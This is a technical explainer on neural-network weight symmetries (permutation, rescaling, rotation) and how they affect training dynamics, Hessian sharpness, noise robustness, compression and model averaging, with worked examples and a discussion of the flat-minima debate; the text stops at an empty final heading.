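# Which weight symmetries of neural networks affect training, flatness and robustness to noise

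## Changing the weights without changing the function

A weight symmetry is a change to a neural network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input. Two networks with the same architecture are equivalent if they compute the same function. Equivalent networks make identical predictions, but they can differ in how they train from then on, how much random noise in the weights damages them, and how steeply the error rises when the weights move a little. Researchers use measures of this steepness to judge how simple a trained network is and how well it will do on new data. A quantity that differs between two equivalent networks cannot be a property of the function they compute, so it matters which symmetries change it.

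### A small network

One hidden layer is enough to show all the relevant parts. Each of the h hidden neurons takes the input vector x, forms a weighted sum wᵢ·x, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias), and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network adds up the results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight aᵢ:

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₕ ReLU(wₕ·x + bₕ)

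If we stack the incoming weights into a matrix W, the biases into a vector b and the outgoing weights into a matrix A, we can write the network as f(x) = A ReLU(Wx + b). This form also covers networks with several outputs.

A network's weights and biases form a list of numbers, θ, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. Its gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss along each weight. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient, from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. The Hessian H(θ) is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. A minimum is sharp if it has a large eigenvalue, since the loss climbs quickly in that direction,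 and flat if all its eigenvalues are small.

### Permutation, rescaling and rotation

The order of the neurons in the sum above is arbitrary. A permutation symmetry reorders them and carries each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights along. If P is a permutation matrix (a single 1 in every row and column, zeros elsewhere), the change is

W → PW, b → Pb, A → APᵀ.

It needs nothing from ReLU except that the same function acts on each neuron separately.

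A rescaling symmetry does depend on ReLU. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so a factor put in before the function comes out unchanged behind it, where the outgoing weight can cancel it:

wᵢ → c wᵢ, bᵢ → c bᵢ, aᵢ → aᵢ / c.

Each neuron can have its own factor, or a whole layer can share one. The bias must be multiplied by the same factor as the incoming weights, otherwise the neuron switches on at a different input. The factor must be positive for ReLU. For tanh, the only factor that works besides 1 is −1, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

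Rotation symmetries appear where two weight matrices multiply each other with no nonlinear function in between. Let the product be M₂M₁ and let R be an orthogonal matrix, meaning RᵀR = I; geometrically R is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Then

M₁ → RM₁, M₂ → M₂Rᵀ

leaves the product as it was. Any invertible matrix G would do in place of R, with G⁻¹ in place of Rᵀ, so the rotations sit inside a larger family that also contains plain scalings. A ReLU layer does not allow general rotations of its hidden neurons, because a rotation mixes the neurons' values before ReLU has acted on each of them.

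The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that a given family of symmetries can reach from it. Permutations give a finite set of separate points, while rescalings give a curve or surface along which the loss is constant. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey these and other families and discuss whether the known families account for all equivalent networks. For ReLU networks they do not, so two equivalent networks may lie on different orbits. For example, a neuron ReLU(wx + b) with w = 0 outputs zero everywhere whether b = 0 or b = −1, but no reordering or rescaling turns one setting into the other. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, list further cases, including neurons whose contributions cancel and duplicates that split one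 neuron's contribution between them. At least in two-layer ReLU networks, the exceptions require some redundancy. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that permutation and rescaling are the only symmetries of such a network as long as no two neurons share the same boundary between zero and positive output.

### Where current language models have rescaling symmetries

Today's language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between positions in the text, and then a feed-forward block processes each position separately. The feed-forward block usually uses a smooth activation function such as GELU or Swish rather than ReLU. Scaling the input of these functions by c does not scale their output by c, so rescaling a plain GELU layer changes what it computes. But Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, finds exact rescaling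 symmetries in other parts of these models.

One is in the gated feed-forward layer, of which the SwiGLU layer in Llama-style models is the usual example. It computes

D [Swish(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)],

where G, U and D are weight matrices (gate, up and down) and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate branch is nonlinear. The U branch is linear, so row i of U can grow by a factor c if column i of D shrinks by the same factor, with the gate left alone. Since ReLU plays no part in this, c may even be negative. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) both give the general form, with any invertible diagonal matrix between U and D. A full rotation is not available here. The hidden neurons of a gated layer can only change places, with gate, up and down matrices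 reordered together, as *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) derives.

Attention has two more pairs of matrices that can be changed together without changing the function. Each attention head multiplies the vector at every position by a value matrix, takes a weighted average over positions, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. No nonlinear function acts between the value and output matrices, so this pair has both the rescaling and the rotation symmetry. Two further matrices produce the queries and keys, whose dot products determine the weights of the average. Doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every dot product unchanged. Applying the same rotation to queries and keys also preserves the dot products, but many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which turns each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. In these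 models, the added rotation cancels only if it commutes with those turns. A single scale factor always commutes with them. Where several query heads share one key and one value matrix, as in grouped-query attention, the whole group has to share one factor.

The last place is the normalisation layer. RMSNorm, the common type, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain. In the usual layout, described in *MXNorm* (2026), this layer sits directly before the query, key and value matrices and again before the gate and up matrices. Shirodkar (2026) notes in *Dead-Direction Conditioners* that the function stays the same if one coordinate's gain is multiplied by c and the matching column of the next matrix is divided by c. Every matrix that reads the normalised vector needs the same correction. The gain can also be folded entirely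 into the next matrix, which *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) does to bring different normalisation layers into one form. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) works out the full symmetry group of multi-head attention but leaves that of a transformer block as an open problem, partly because of these extra scalings.

Engineers routinely change a network's weights without changing its function. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points to compression tools that even out the weight ranges of adjacent layers before rounding the weights, shift scale from a layer's activations into its weight matrix, or rotate the internal vectors before deleting some of their coordinates. Ordinary training can also produce unequal scales. In Pythia 410M, a public language model, Kim measured query and key norms that differed by a factor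 of up to about 6 in the deep layers. The eight checkpoints in the gradient study were closer to balance; scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to equalise their paired matrices.

### The orthogonality test

All the symmetries defined so far are linear in the weights, so one matrix T, acting on the whole list θ, describes each of them. Suppose T is invertible and never alters the function. Then L(Tθ) = L(θ) for every θ, and differentiating both sides with the chain rule gives

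Tᵀ ∇L(Tθ) = ∇L(θ), hence ∇L(Tθ) = T⁻ᵀ ∇L(θ).

The new gradient is the old one multiplied by the inverse transpose of T. Differentiating again gives TᵀH(Tθ)T = H(θ), or

H(Tθ) = T⁻ᵀ H(θ) T⁻¹.

For rescaling, where T is diagonal, this means that multiplying a weight by c divides its gradient by c, as Dinh and colleagues had already derived in 2017. The derivation assumes that the loss depends only on the network's outputs. If the loss also penalizes the sum of squared weights, the result no longer holds for rescaling, but it still holds for permutations and rotations, which leave that sum unchanged.

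Now compare two ways of taking a gradient step, writing g for ∇L(θ). Stepping first and transforming afterwards leads to

T(θ − ηg) = Tθ − ηTg.

Transforming first and stepping afterwards leads to

Tθ − ηT⁻ᵀg.

The two results agree for every possible g exactly when T = T⁻ᵀ, or equivalently TᵀT = I, which means that T is orthogonal. An orthogonal T preserves all Euclidean distances in weight space. The results can also agree for a particular g when T is not orthogonal. At a minimum, for example, the gradient is zero and neither network moves. If each step commutes with T, then by induction the entire run from Tθ is the transformed copy of the run from θ, provided both runs use the same data in the same order. An optimizer with this property is called equivariant under T.

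Gradient descent depends on distance in weight space. It moves from θ to θ − ηg, the point θ′ that minimises η g·θ′ + ½‖θ′ − θ‖², and so balances the predicted fall in the loss against the squared distance travelled. A symmetry that stretches some directions and squeezes others leaves the function the same but changes the distance penalty for moving along them.

The Hessian leads to the same condition. For orthogonal T, H(Tθ) = T H(θ) Tᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues as H(θ). If T is not orthogonal, the eigenvalues change for some Hessians, including the identity matrix. The same condition applies to independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every weight. Adding noise ε to Tθ has the same effect on the function as adding T⁻¹ε to θ, and T⁻¹ε has covariance σ²(TᵀT)⁻¹, which equals σ²I only if T is orthogonal.

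A permutation passes the test because reordering the entries of a list does not change distances. A rotation symmetry also passes, since it applies R to every column of one matrix and to every row of the other. Rescaling multiplies some weights by c and others by 1/c, so for positive c, T is orthogonal only when c = 1. A sign flip (c = −1) passes in architectures that allow it. The test also works for nonlinear symmetries if T is replaced by the matrix of derivatives of the change. For example, if the network ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, adding the same vector to every row of the last weight matrix does not change the function. This shift moves all points equally, so its derivative is the identity and the gradient does not change.

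Papers use the terms "reparametrization" and "invariant" in different ways, which can mislead readers. Many papers call weight symmetries reparametrizations. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes the two. A symmetry moves points within one weight space under one loss function, while a reparametrization describes every point in new coordinates and rewrites the loss to match, as when a program stores the logarithm of a variance. The chain rule is the same in both settings. Zhao and colleagues call a training algorithm invariant if the run from a transformed start ends somewhere on the orbit of the original run's endpoint. This condition is weaker than equivariance because the transformation that connects the two endpoints may differ from the one at the start.

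The test as stated is for plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, scales each weight's step separately, so it fails the test for most rotations.

### A network with two weights

The smallest case that shows the effect is f(x) = a ReLU(wx), trained on one example, x = 1, with target 2. At (w, a) = (1, 1), the output is 1. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing a by 10 gives (10, 0.1), which computes the same function. If the loss is half the squared error, it equals ½(wa − 2)² for positive w, so its slope is (wa − 2)a along w and (wa − 2)w along a.

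| Start (w, a) | Gradient | Output after a step of 0.01 | Output after a step of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1.0201 | 1.1025 |
| (10, 0.1) | (−0.1, −10) | 2.0002 | 6.003 |

The same rescaling can speed up learning or make it overshoot, depending on the step size. With a step size of 0.01, the balanced network barely moves, while the rescaled one reaches the target almost exactly. With a step size of 0.05, the balanced network's loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.40, but the rescaled network goes far past the target and its loss rises to about 8.

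The smaller step takes the balanced network to (1.01, 1.01), and the rescaled copy of that point is (10.1, 0.101). The network at (10, 0.1) instead goes to (10.001, 0.2). To match the copy, its large weight should have moved 100 times as far and its small weight 100 times less. This factor is c², because rescaling divides the large weight's gradient by c while multiplying the movement it needs by c, and does the reverse for the small weight.

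The Hessian explains the overshoot. At (1, 1) it is the identity matrix, so both curvatures are 1. At (10, 0.1) the curvatures are 0.01 and 100. Along a direction with curvature 100, a step size of 0.01 reaches the minimum of a quadratic in one step. A step size of 0.05 goes five times as far, which takes the output from 1 to about 6. The determinant of the Hessian is 1 at both points because the factors 10 and 1/10 cancel, which happens only for a neuron with as many outgoing weights as incoming weights and biases combined. In general, the determinant also changes, by the factor (det T)⁻², as Kristiadi and colleagues show.

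In a transformer with 123.8 million parameters, the damage is smaller but still large. Kim trained the model for 10,000 steps, reset the optimizer (AdamW, a variant of Adam) and rescaled the matrix pairs, more strongly in deeper layers. The rescaling changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001. After 5,000 more steps, the rescaled model had a perplexity of 24.62 (lower is better), against 20.84 for the model left alone. Restoring the balance at the restart and at intervals afterwards brought the perplexity to 20.85. The imbalance was deliberate and severe, and rebalancing made almost no difference in a comparable model without it.

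Gradients are also used as measurements, and the inverse-transpose law can make these misleading even without further training. Some pruning methods delete the attention heads with the smallest gradients, on the theory that these heads matter least. Kim proves that suitable rescalings can rank the heads in any order, provided none of the gradients involved is zero. In the largest of 14 pruning comparisons, 22 heads were removed from each of two equivalent versions of one sentiment classifier, and four of the 22 differed between the versions. After pruning, one version had an accuracy of 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is close to chance for two classes.

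## Reordering the hidden neurons

If two training runs start from permuted copies of one network and use the same data in the same order, the networks remain permuted copies of each other at every step. This follows from the orthogonality test, because a permutation only reorders the list of weights. The result can fail if the training procedure treats neurons differently, and the step-by-step proof shows where this can happen.

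### The proof for stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient on a small batch of examples instead of the whole training set. Let Lₖ be the loss on the batch at step k, and let T be the matrix that reorders the list θ. In *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) trace the gradient back through the layers to show that permuting a network permutes its gradient, so ∇Lₖ(Tθ) = T∇Lₖ(θ). They then extend this to every training step by induction.

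The result for the gradient is the inverse-transpose law again, with T⁻ᵀ = T because T is orthogonal:

∇Lₖ(Tθ) = T ∇Lₖ(θ).

Now let one run start at θ₀ and the other at θ′₀ = Tθ₀. Suppose that θ′ₖ = Tθₖ after k steps, which is true for k = 0. The next step gives

θ′ₖ₊₁ = θ′ₖ − η∇Lₖ(θ′ₖ) = Tθₖ − ηT∇Lₖ(θₖ) = Tθₖ₊₁.

By induction, the relation holds at every step. The proof works for any number of layers. Laurent and colleagues extend it to convolutional networks, where the permutation moves whole channels.

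The network f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ ReLU(w₂x) + a₃ ReLU(w₃x) is small enough that one training step can be computed by hand. The only training example is x = 1 with target 3, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1. A second network has the same three neurons in reverse order.

| | Original order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights w | (1, 2, −1) | (−1, 2, 1) |
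| Outgoing weights a | (1, 0.5, 3) | (3, 0.5, 1) |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient for w | (−1, −0.5, 0) | (0, −0.5, −1) |
| Gradient for a | (−1, −2, 0) | (0, −2, −1) |
| w after the step | (1.1, 2.05, −1) | (−1, 2.05, 1.1) |
| a after the step | (1.1, 0.7, 3) | (3, 0.7, 1.1) |
| Output after the step | 2.645 | 2.645 |

The neuron with incoming weight −1 is switched off at x = 1, so it has zero gradient and stays put in both networks.

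### Momentum, weight decay, Adam and fine-tuning

Momentum replaces the gradient with a running average of past gradients, m ← βm + g. If m and g are permuted copies of those in the first run, the new m is too. Weight decay commutes with reordering because it subtracts the same fraction of every weight. Clipping the gradient to a maximum length also commutes with reordering, because a permutation preserves length.

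Adam keeps running averages of the gradient, m, and the squared gradient, v, and moves each weight by an amount proportional to m/√v, with a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. It does this entry by entry, with the same constants for every entry, so the induction carries over once it includes m and v. In the three-neuron example, Adam's first step moves each weight with a nonzero gradient by about 0.1 in both networks, and both outputs become about 2.47. Laurent and colleagues state this extension to Adam without a written proof. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) gives a more general version as a theorem. The theorem allows any reordering of the weights, even one that changes the function, with the loss rewritten to match. For a permutation symmetry, the rewritten loss is the same as the original.

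Step sizes may differ between layers, since the permutation only exchanges neurons within a layer, but they must not depend on a neuron's position within its layer. Laurent and colleagues suspect that VeLO, an optimizer whose update rule is a trained neural network, lacks the property, but they have not tested this.

Fine-tuning makes the same kind of weight update using new data, so two networks that are permuted copies of each other remain so afterwards. If fine-tuning resumes with Adam's stored averages, those averages need to be reordered in the same way as the weights.

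### Random noise in the weights

The orthogonality test covers independent Gaussian noise with the same variance in every weight. For permutations, the noise only has to be independent and identically distributed within each layer, and it need not be Gaussian. Adding noise ε to the permuted network has the same effect as adding the reordered noise Tᵀε to the original. This reordering moves entries only within a layer, so it leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The damage therefore has the same distribution and the same average for both networks, although a single draw of the noise can hurt one more than the other.

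Laurent and colleagues prove that training is equally likely to end at any permuted copy of a given solution if the starting weights within each layer are independent and identically distributed. To illustrate this, they trained 10,000 networks with two hidden neurons on two well-separated clusters of points. In a plot of the two outgoing weights, the main concentration of solutions appeared twice, once for each order of the neurons.

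### Where the order of the neurons matters

Dropout sets a random selection of neurons to zero at each training step. With the same random seed, it switches off the same positions in both networks, but these positions now hold different neurons, so the runs separate. The proof holds again if the dropout masks are permuted along with the neurons. Even without that correction, the two runs have the same distribution over seeds, because dropout treats all positions alike. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that trains few parameters, has the same complication. It freezes a weight matrix and trains a correction BA made of two thin matrices, of which A starts at random. If the neurons that feed the weight matrix are reordered, the columns of A must be reordered in the same way.

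The result of a floating-point sum also depends on the order of its terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ equals 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 equals 1, because neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart. The next layer sums the hidden neurons' contributions, so reordering the neurons can change the last digits of the result. Training can amplify such differences over many steps until the weights of the two runs are visibly different. Parallel hardware that varies its order of summation can cause the same drift between two runs of one unpermuted network.

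Compression can introduce much larger differences, because many methods process neighbouring weights in blocks. In block-wise (or per-group) quantization, each block of consecutive numbers shares one scale, usually its largest absolute value divided by the largest available integer. Suppose the integers run from −7 to 7 and each block has two entries. In the row (7, 0.4, 7, 0.4), both blocks have a scale of 1, so each 0.4 rounds to 0. In the order (7, 7, 0.4, 0.4), the second block has a scale of 0.4/7, so rounding changes none of the weights.

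In *PermuQuant*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in an image generator, where different random orders of the channels (the coordinates of a layer's input vector) gave noticeably different rounding errors in the activations. They bound the expected error by a constant times the sum of the blocks' largest mean squares, and prove that sorting the channels by mean square minimises this sum. But activations and weights must share one order, and the best order for one may be bad for the other, so their method sorts by a weighted combination of the two. It keeps the new order only if this reduces the error on test inputs by enough.

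The best order depends on the compression method. Some methods first rotate each block of activations to spread a very large value over the whole block. For these, *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) recommends distributing large channels evenly so that no block has much more total magnitude than the others. Across four models, this reordering cut the quantization error per token by 37.5–40.5% on average compared with the original order. The new order can be built into the surrounding layers in advance, so the uncompressed model still computes the same function. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), a survey, describes a similar 2024 method called DuQuant, which ranks the outlier channels and assigns them to blocks in a back-and-forth order.

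N:M sparsity also works on blocks, setting N of every M consecutive weights to zero. Recent Nvidia chips can process this pattern quickly when N is 2 and M is 4. If 2:4 pruning keeps the two largest weights in each block, the row (9, 8, 7, 6, 1, 1, 1, 1) loses its 7 and 6. Reordering the row to (9, 8, 1, 1, 7, 6, 1, 1) keeps both. Finding a good order is hard, since even 16 channels can be split into four blocks of four in about 2.6 million ways. The total magnitude of the weights kept is also an unreliable guide to which order is best. In *PermLLM*, Zou, Yin and colleagues (2025) give a small example in which the order that preserves the most magnitude produces a larger output error than no reordering at all. They instead learn the order by minimising the output error directly.

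Reordering the hidden neurons does not change the sum of squared weights, the eigenvalues of the Hessian or the average effect of independent noise, but it can change a simplicity measure based on how well the network tolerates block-wise compression.

### Comparing and averaging two networks

Permuting the hidden neurons of two networks in the same way preserves the distance between their weights, but permuting only one network's neurons generally changes it. A permutation doesn't change a network's distance from its starting weights, because it applies to the weights at both the start and the end of training. The distance between two separately trained networks does depend on the arbitrary order of the neurons in each.

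Averaging has the same problem. The two starting networks in the three-neuron table compute the same function but are a distance of 4 apart. Their average has incoming weights (0, 2, 0) and outgoing weights (2, 0.5, 2), so two of its neurons contribute nothing to its output. Both original networks output 2 at x = 1 and 3 at x = −1, but the average outputs 1 and 0.

Researchers measure this damage with the loss barrier, L(½θ₁ + ½θ₂) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)), which is the loss of the averaged network minus the average loss of the two. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between them. Independently trained networks usually are not, but aligning their neurons often helps. One method runs both networks on the same inputs, correlates the activations of each neuron in one network with those of each neuron in the other, and reorders one network to maximize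 the total correlation between matched neurons. This leaves the function of each network unchanged but can greatly reduce the barrier.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that independently trained networks are generally linearly mode connected once their neurons are suitably permuted. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) notes that linear connectivity does not always hold outside computer vision and derives cases in which it fails. Permutations alone may also not be enough for some architectures. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* also uses rotations to align transformers, which RMSNorm allows because no function acts on individual coordinates directly after it.

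### Networks without permutation symmetry

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, tested the role of symmetries by building networks without them. In their W-asymmetric networks, some of each neuron's incoming weights stay fixed at random values throughout training, and each neuron has a different set of fixed weights. All networks of one architecture share these fixed weights, so two neurons can no longer swap places. Their σ-asymmetric networks keep ordinary weights but replace the activation function with one that mixes the neurons through a fixed random matrix.

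They then averaged pairs of independently trained networks. The table shows the mean barrier in test loss (lower is better). Git Re-Basin is an alignment method for ordinary networks.

| Network and data | Standard | Standard, aligned with Git Re-Basin | σ-asymmetric | W-asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 images | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet 8 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
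| Graph network, citation data | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

Without alignment, averaging worked best for the W-asymmetric networks, although they were not consistently closer together in weight space. In a similar run with graph networks, they were closer together than standard networks, with a distance per weight of 0.000159 against 0.000174. In a large collection of ResNets, they were farther apart (0.0051 against 0.0034).

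Lim and colleagues also trained Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights. After 50 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, a standard 16-layer network reached 13.5% test accuracy, while its W-asymmetric version reached 55.2%. For a 20-layer ResNet, both versions reached about 82%.

These experiments change more than the symmetry. The standard ResNets took 11 epochs on average to reach 70% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the most asymmetric versions took up to 72. In the large collection, the average test accuracy was 73.8% for standard networks and 64.0% for W-asymmetric ones. Lim and colleagues also trained models to predict a network's accuracy from its weights. These predictions were better for W-asymmetric networks even when the predictor was already unaffected by neuron order, which suggests that removing the symmetry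 is not the only cause of the improvement.

In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of which weights are fixed separately from the effect of their size. When all fixed weights are set to zero, each neuron lacks a different set of inputs, and Lim and colleagues had proved that this pattern removes the permutation symmetry. Yet the barrier between unaligned networks remained high, and alignment helped about as much as it does for standard networks. With large fixed weights, averaging networks without aligning them worked for fully connected networks and to some degree for ResNets.

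Their explanation is that neurons can remain nearly interchangeable on the inputs that occur in the data. If neighbouring pixels are correlated, a neuron that lacks one pixel can get much the same information from the others. Large fixed weights make neurons harder to interchange, because a neuron then needs large trainable weights to match another. The effect depends on how many directions the data vary in. In networks with 64 hidden neurons and large fixed weights, averaging reduced training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points for data that varied in 2 directions, 15.7 points for 8 directions and 6.1 points for 32, though each case included only two pairs of networks.

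Large fixed weights also help averaging more directly. Bürgin and colleagues prove that when the fixed part of a ReLU layer dominates the trainable part, averaging the weights of two such layers nearly averages their outputs, because few neurons switch on or off between the two sets of weights. But training can then change the layer's features only a little, which fits the slow training and lower accuracy that Lim and colleagues observed. The low barriers in W-asymmetric networks are therefore weak evidence that permutation symmetry alone keeps ordinary networks from averaging well. Alignment is a cleaner test because it leaves both networks' functions unchanged, and it removed only about 38% of the barrier in the standard-width ResNet. Lim and colleagues suggest that Git Re-Basin may have missed the best permutation or that other symmetries may matter too.

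## Rescaling a ReLU network to make its minimum sharper

Unlike a permutation, a rescaling generally changes the eigenvalues of the Hessian, so it can make a minimum sharper without changing the network's predictions. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this fact in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to argue against a popular explanation of why neural networks generalise, that is, do well on data outside the training set. According to that explanation, a network generalises better if its training ends at a flat minimum.

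### The flat-minima hypothesis

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced an algorithm that searches for flat minima in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and gave the full argument for it in *Flat Minima* (1997). They define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. Weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely than weights at a sharp one, so they take fewer bits to describe. If weight i can vary by Δᵢ in either direction without much effect on the outputs, describing it takes about −log₂ Δᵢ bits plus a constant. The total for all weights is therefore low when the box with half-widths Δᵢ has a large volume. By the minimum description length principle, a model that takes fewer bits to describe should overfit less.

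Their algorithm minimises the training error plus a penalty that approximates this bit count. In one test, they trained networks on 200 noisy points from a task where no classifier can get below 9.27% error. Ten networks trained normally ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this limit. Ten trained for flatness from the same starting weights ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) made the hypothesis popular again with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with Adam until the loss stopped falling, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches containing 10% of the training data. To measure sharpness, they searched a box around the solution for the largest rise in the loss, divided this rise by one plus the loss at the solution, and multiplied by 100. The half-width of the box along a weight θᵢ was ε(|θᵢ| +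 1). The table shows their averages over five runs, with ε = 0.001.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
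| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Large batches gave sharper minima and lower test accuracy in every case. Keskar and colleagues repeated the measurement in random 100-dimensional subspaces of weight space, where the large-batch solutions were 12 to 84 times as sharp. They suggest that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp basins until they reach a flat one. Their evidence is numerical, and they leave a proof as an open question. Zhang, Reid and colleagues point out in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) that several later papers, including *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), argued that a different learning rate can compensate for the batch size. This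 complicates some of Keskar and colleagues' conclusions.

### Sharper copies of the same function

Dinh and colleagues study ReLU networks with one output and, for simplicity, no biases. When there is one hidden layer, they use a single rescaling factor c for the whole layer. In the earlier two-weight network, where the loss is ½(wa − 2)² for positive w, the points with wa = 2 are all minima and lie on one orbit.

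Dinh and colleagues prove that the region of nearly constant loss has infinite volume around every minimum of such a network at which neither layer is zero, so these minima are all equally flat if flatness means that volume. The proof starts with a small cube around the minimum on which the loss rises by less than ε. Rescaling by c moves the cube along the orbit without changing the loss at any of its points, and multiplies its volume by c^(n₁ − n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If n₁ and n₂ differ, a suitable c makes the volume arbitrarily large. If they are equal, the volume stays the same, but a large enough c moves the cube so far that it no longer overlaps its old position. Repeating this step gives infinitely many separate copies of equal volume, and the intermediate values of c connect them into one region.

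In the two-weight network, the loss is below 0.005 wherever wa is between 1.9 and 2.1. For a given w, this region is 0.2/w wide in the direction of a, so its area between w = 1 and w = W is 0.2 ln W, which grows without limit as W increases.

This theorem doesn't apply to the networks of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, because they had sigmoid units and weights limited to the range from −30 to 30. Their algorithm also measures a box inside the region instead of the whole region. But rescaling would affect the box in a ReLU network too, because its volume changes by the same factor as the cube's. The bit count then changes by (n₂ − n₁) log₂ c. If the first layer has 1,000 more weights than the second, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's saves 1,000 bits without making the function any simpler. This happens because the weights can now be less precise in absolute terms, while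 the range of values to encode stays the same.

Rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum arbitrarily large, provided that the Hessian is not zero. The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues there, so its trace is positive and at least one diagonal entry γ is positive. If γ belongs to a weight in the first layer, rescaling that layer by c turns the entry into γ/c², which grows without limit as c approaches zero. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so it grows too, and so does the trace. If γ belongs to the second layer, shrinking that layer has the same effect. In the two-weight network, the eigenvalues at a minimum are 0, in the direction of the orbit, and w² + a², which is 5 at (1, 2) and 400.01 at (0.1, 20). Dinh and colleagues conclude that whenever one minimum generalises better than another, the better one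 has a rescaled copy that is sharper than the other.

Some researchers call a minimum flat even if a few eigenvalues of the Hessian are large, as long as most are small. Dinh and colleagues therefore ask how many eigenvalues a rescaling can raise together. They prove that in a network with several hidden layers, at least r − n_min eigenvalues can exceed any chosen value at once, where r is the rank of the Hessian (the number of its non-zero eigenvalues) and n_min is the number of weights in the smallest weight matrix. The rescaling multiplies every weight matrix except the smallest by c < 1 and enlarges the smallest one to compensate.

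Their proof uses inequalities for the singular values of matrix products, but there is a shorter proof. The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so deleting the rows and columns that correspond to the smallest matrix's weights lowers its rank by at most n_min. The remaining block therefore has at least r − n_min non-zero eigenvalues, which all grow because rescaling multiplies the block by 1/c². The full Hessian has at least as many eigenvalues above any threshold as this block has.

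The number of Hessian eigenvalues that rescaling can raise together depends on the architecture. If the smallest weight matrix has 512 weights and the Hessian's rank is 10,000, at least 9,488 of the non-zero eigenvalues can be raised. If the rank is below 512, the theorem guarantees nothing. Dinh and colleagues conjecture that the number is high for thin, deep networks. Biases can reduce it, because in a deep network each bias must be multiplied by the combined factor of all layers up to its own.

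Sharpness can also mean the worst loss within a small ball of radius ε around the minimum. Rescaling can increase this sharpness by shrinking the first layer until its norm is ε. The ball then contains a point where every weight of that layer is zero and the network gives the same output for every input. The worst loss in the ball is therefore at least the loss of the best constant function. With ε = 0.1, the worst loss near (1, 2) in the two-weight network is about 0.026. Near (0.1, 20), a step of 0.1 takes w to zero, where the output is 0 and the loss is 2.

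The same argument works for the box that Keskar and colleagues used, because the "+1" in its half-width makes it extend at least ε on either side of every weight, however small. Without this term, the box would scale with the weights, and rescaling would not affect the measurement.

Dinh and colleagues say that they could not show a similar problem for sharpness in a random subspace. Their proof depends on the direction that takes one layer to zero, and a random 100-dimensional subspace of a large weight space is unlikely to come close to it. But the result for the trace suggests that rescaling can inflate this measure too. The average curvature along a random direction equals the trace of the Hessian divided by the number of weights, and rescaling can make the trace arbitrarily large. A large network needs a stronger rescaling, because an eigenvalue of 1,000 adds only 0.001 to the average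 when there are a million weights.

### Changing the coordinates

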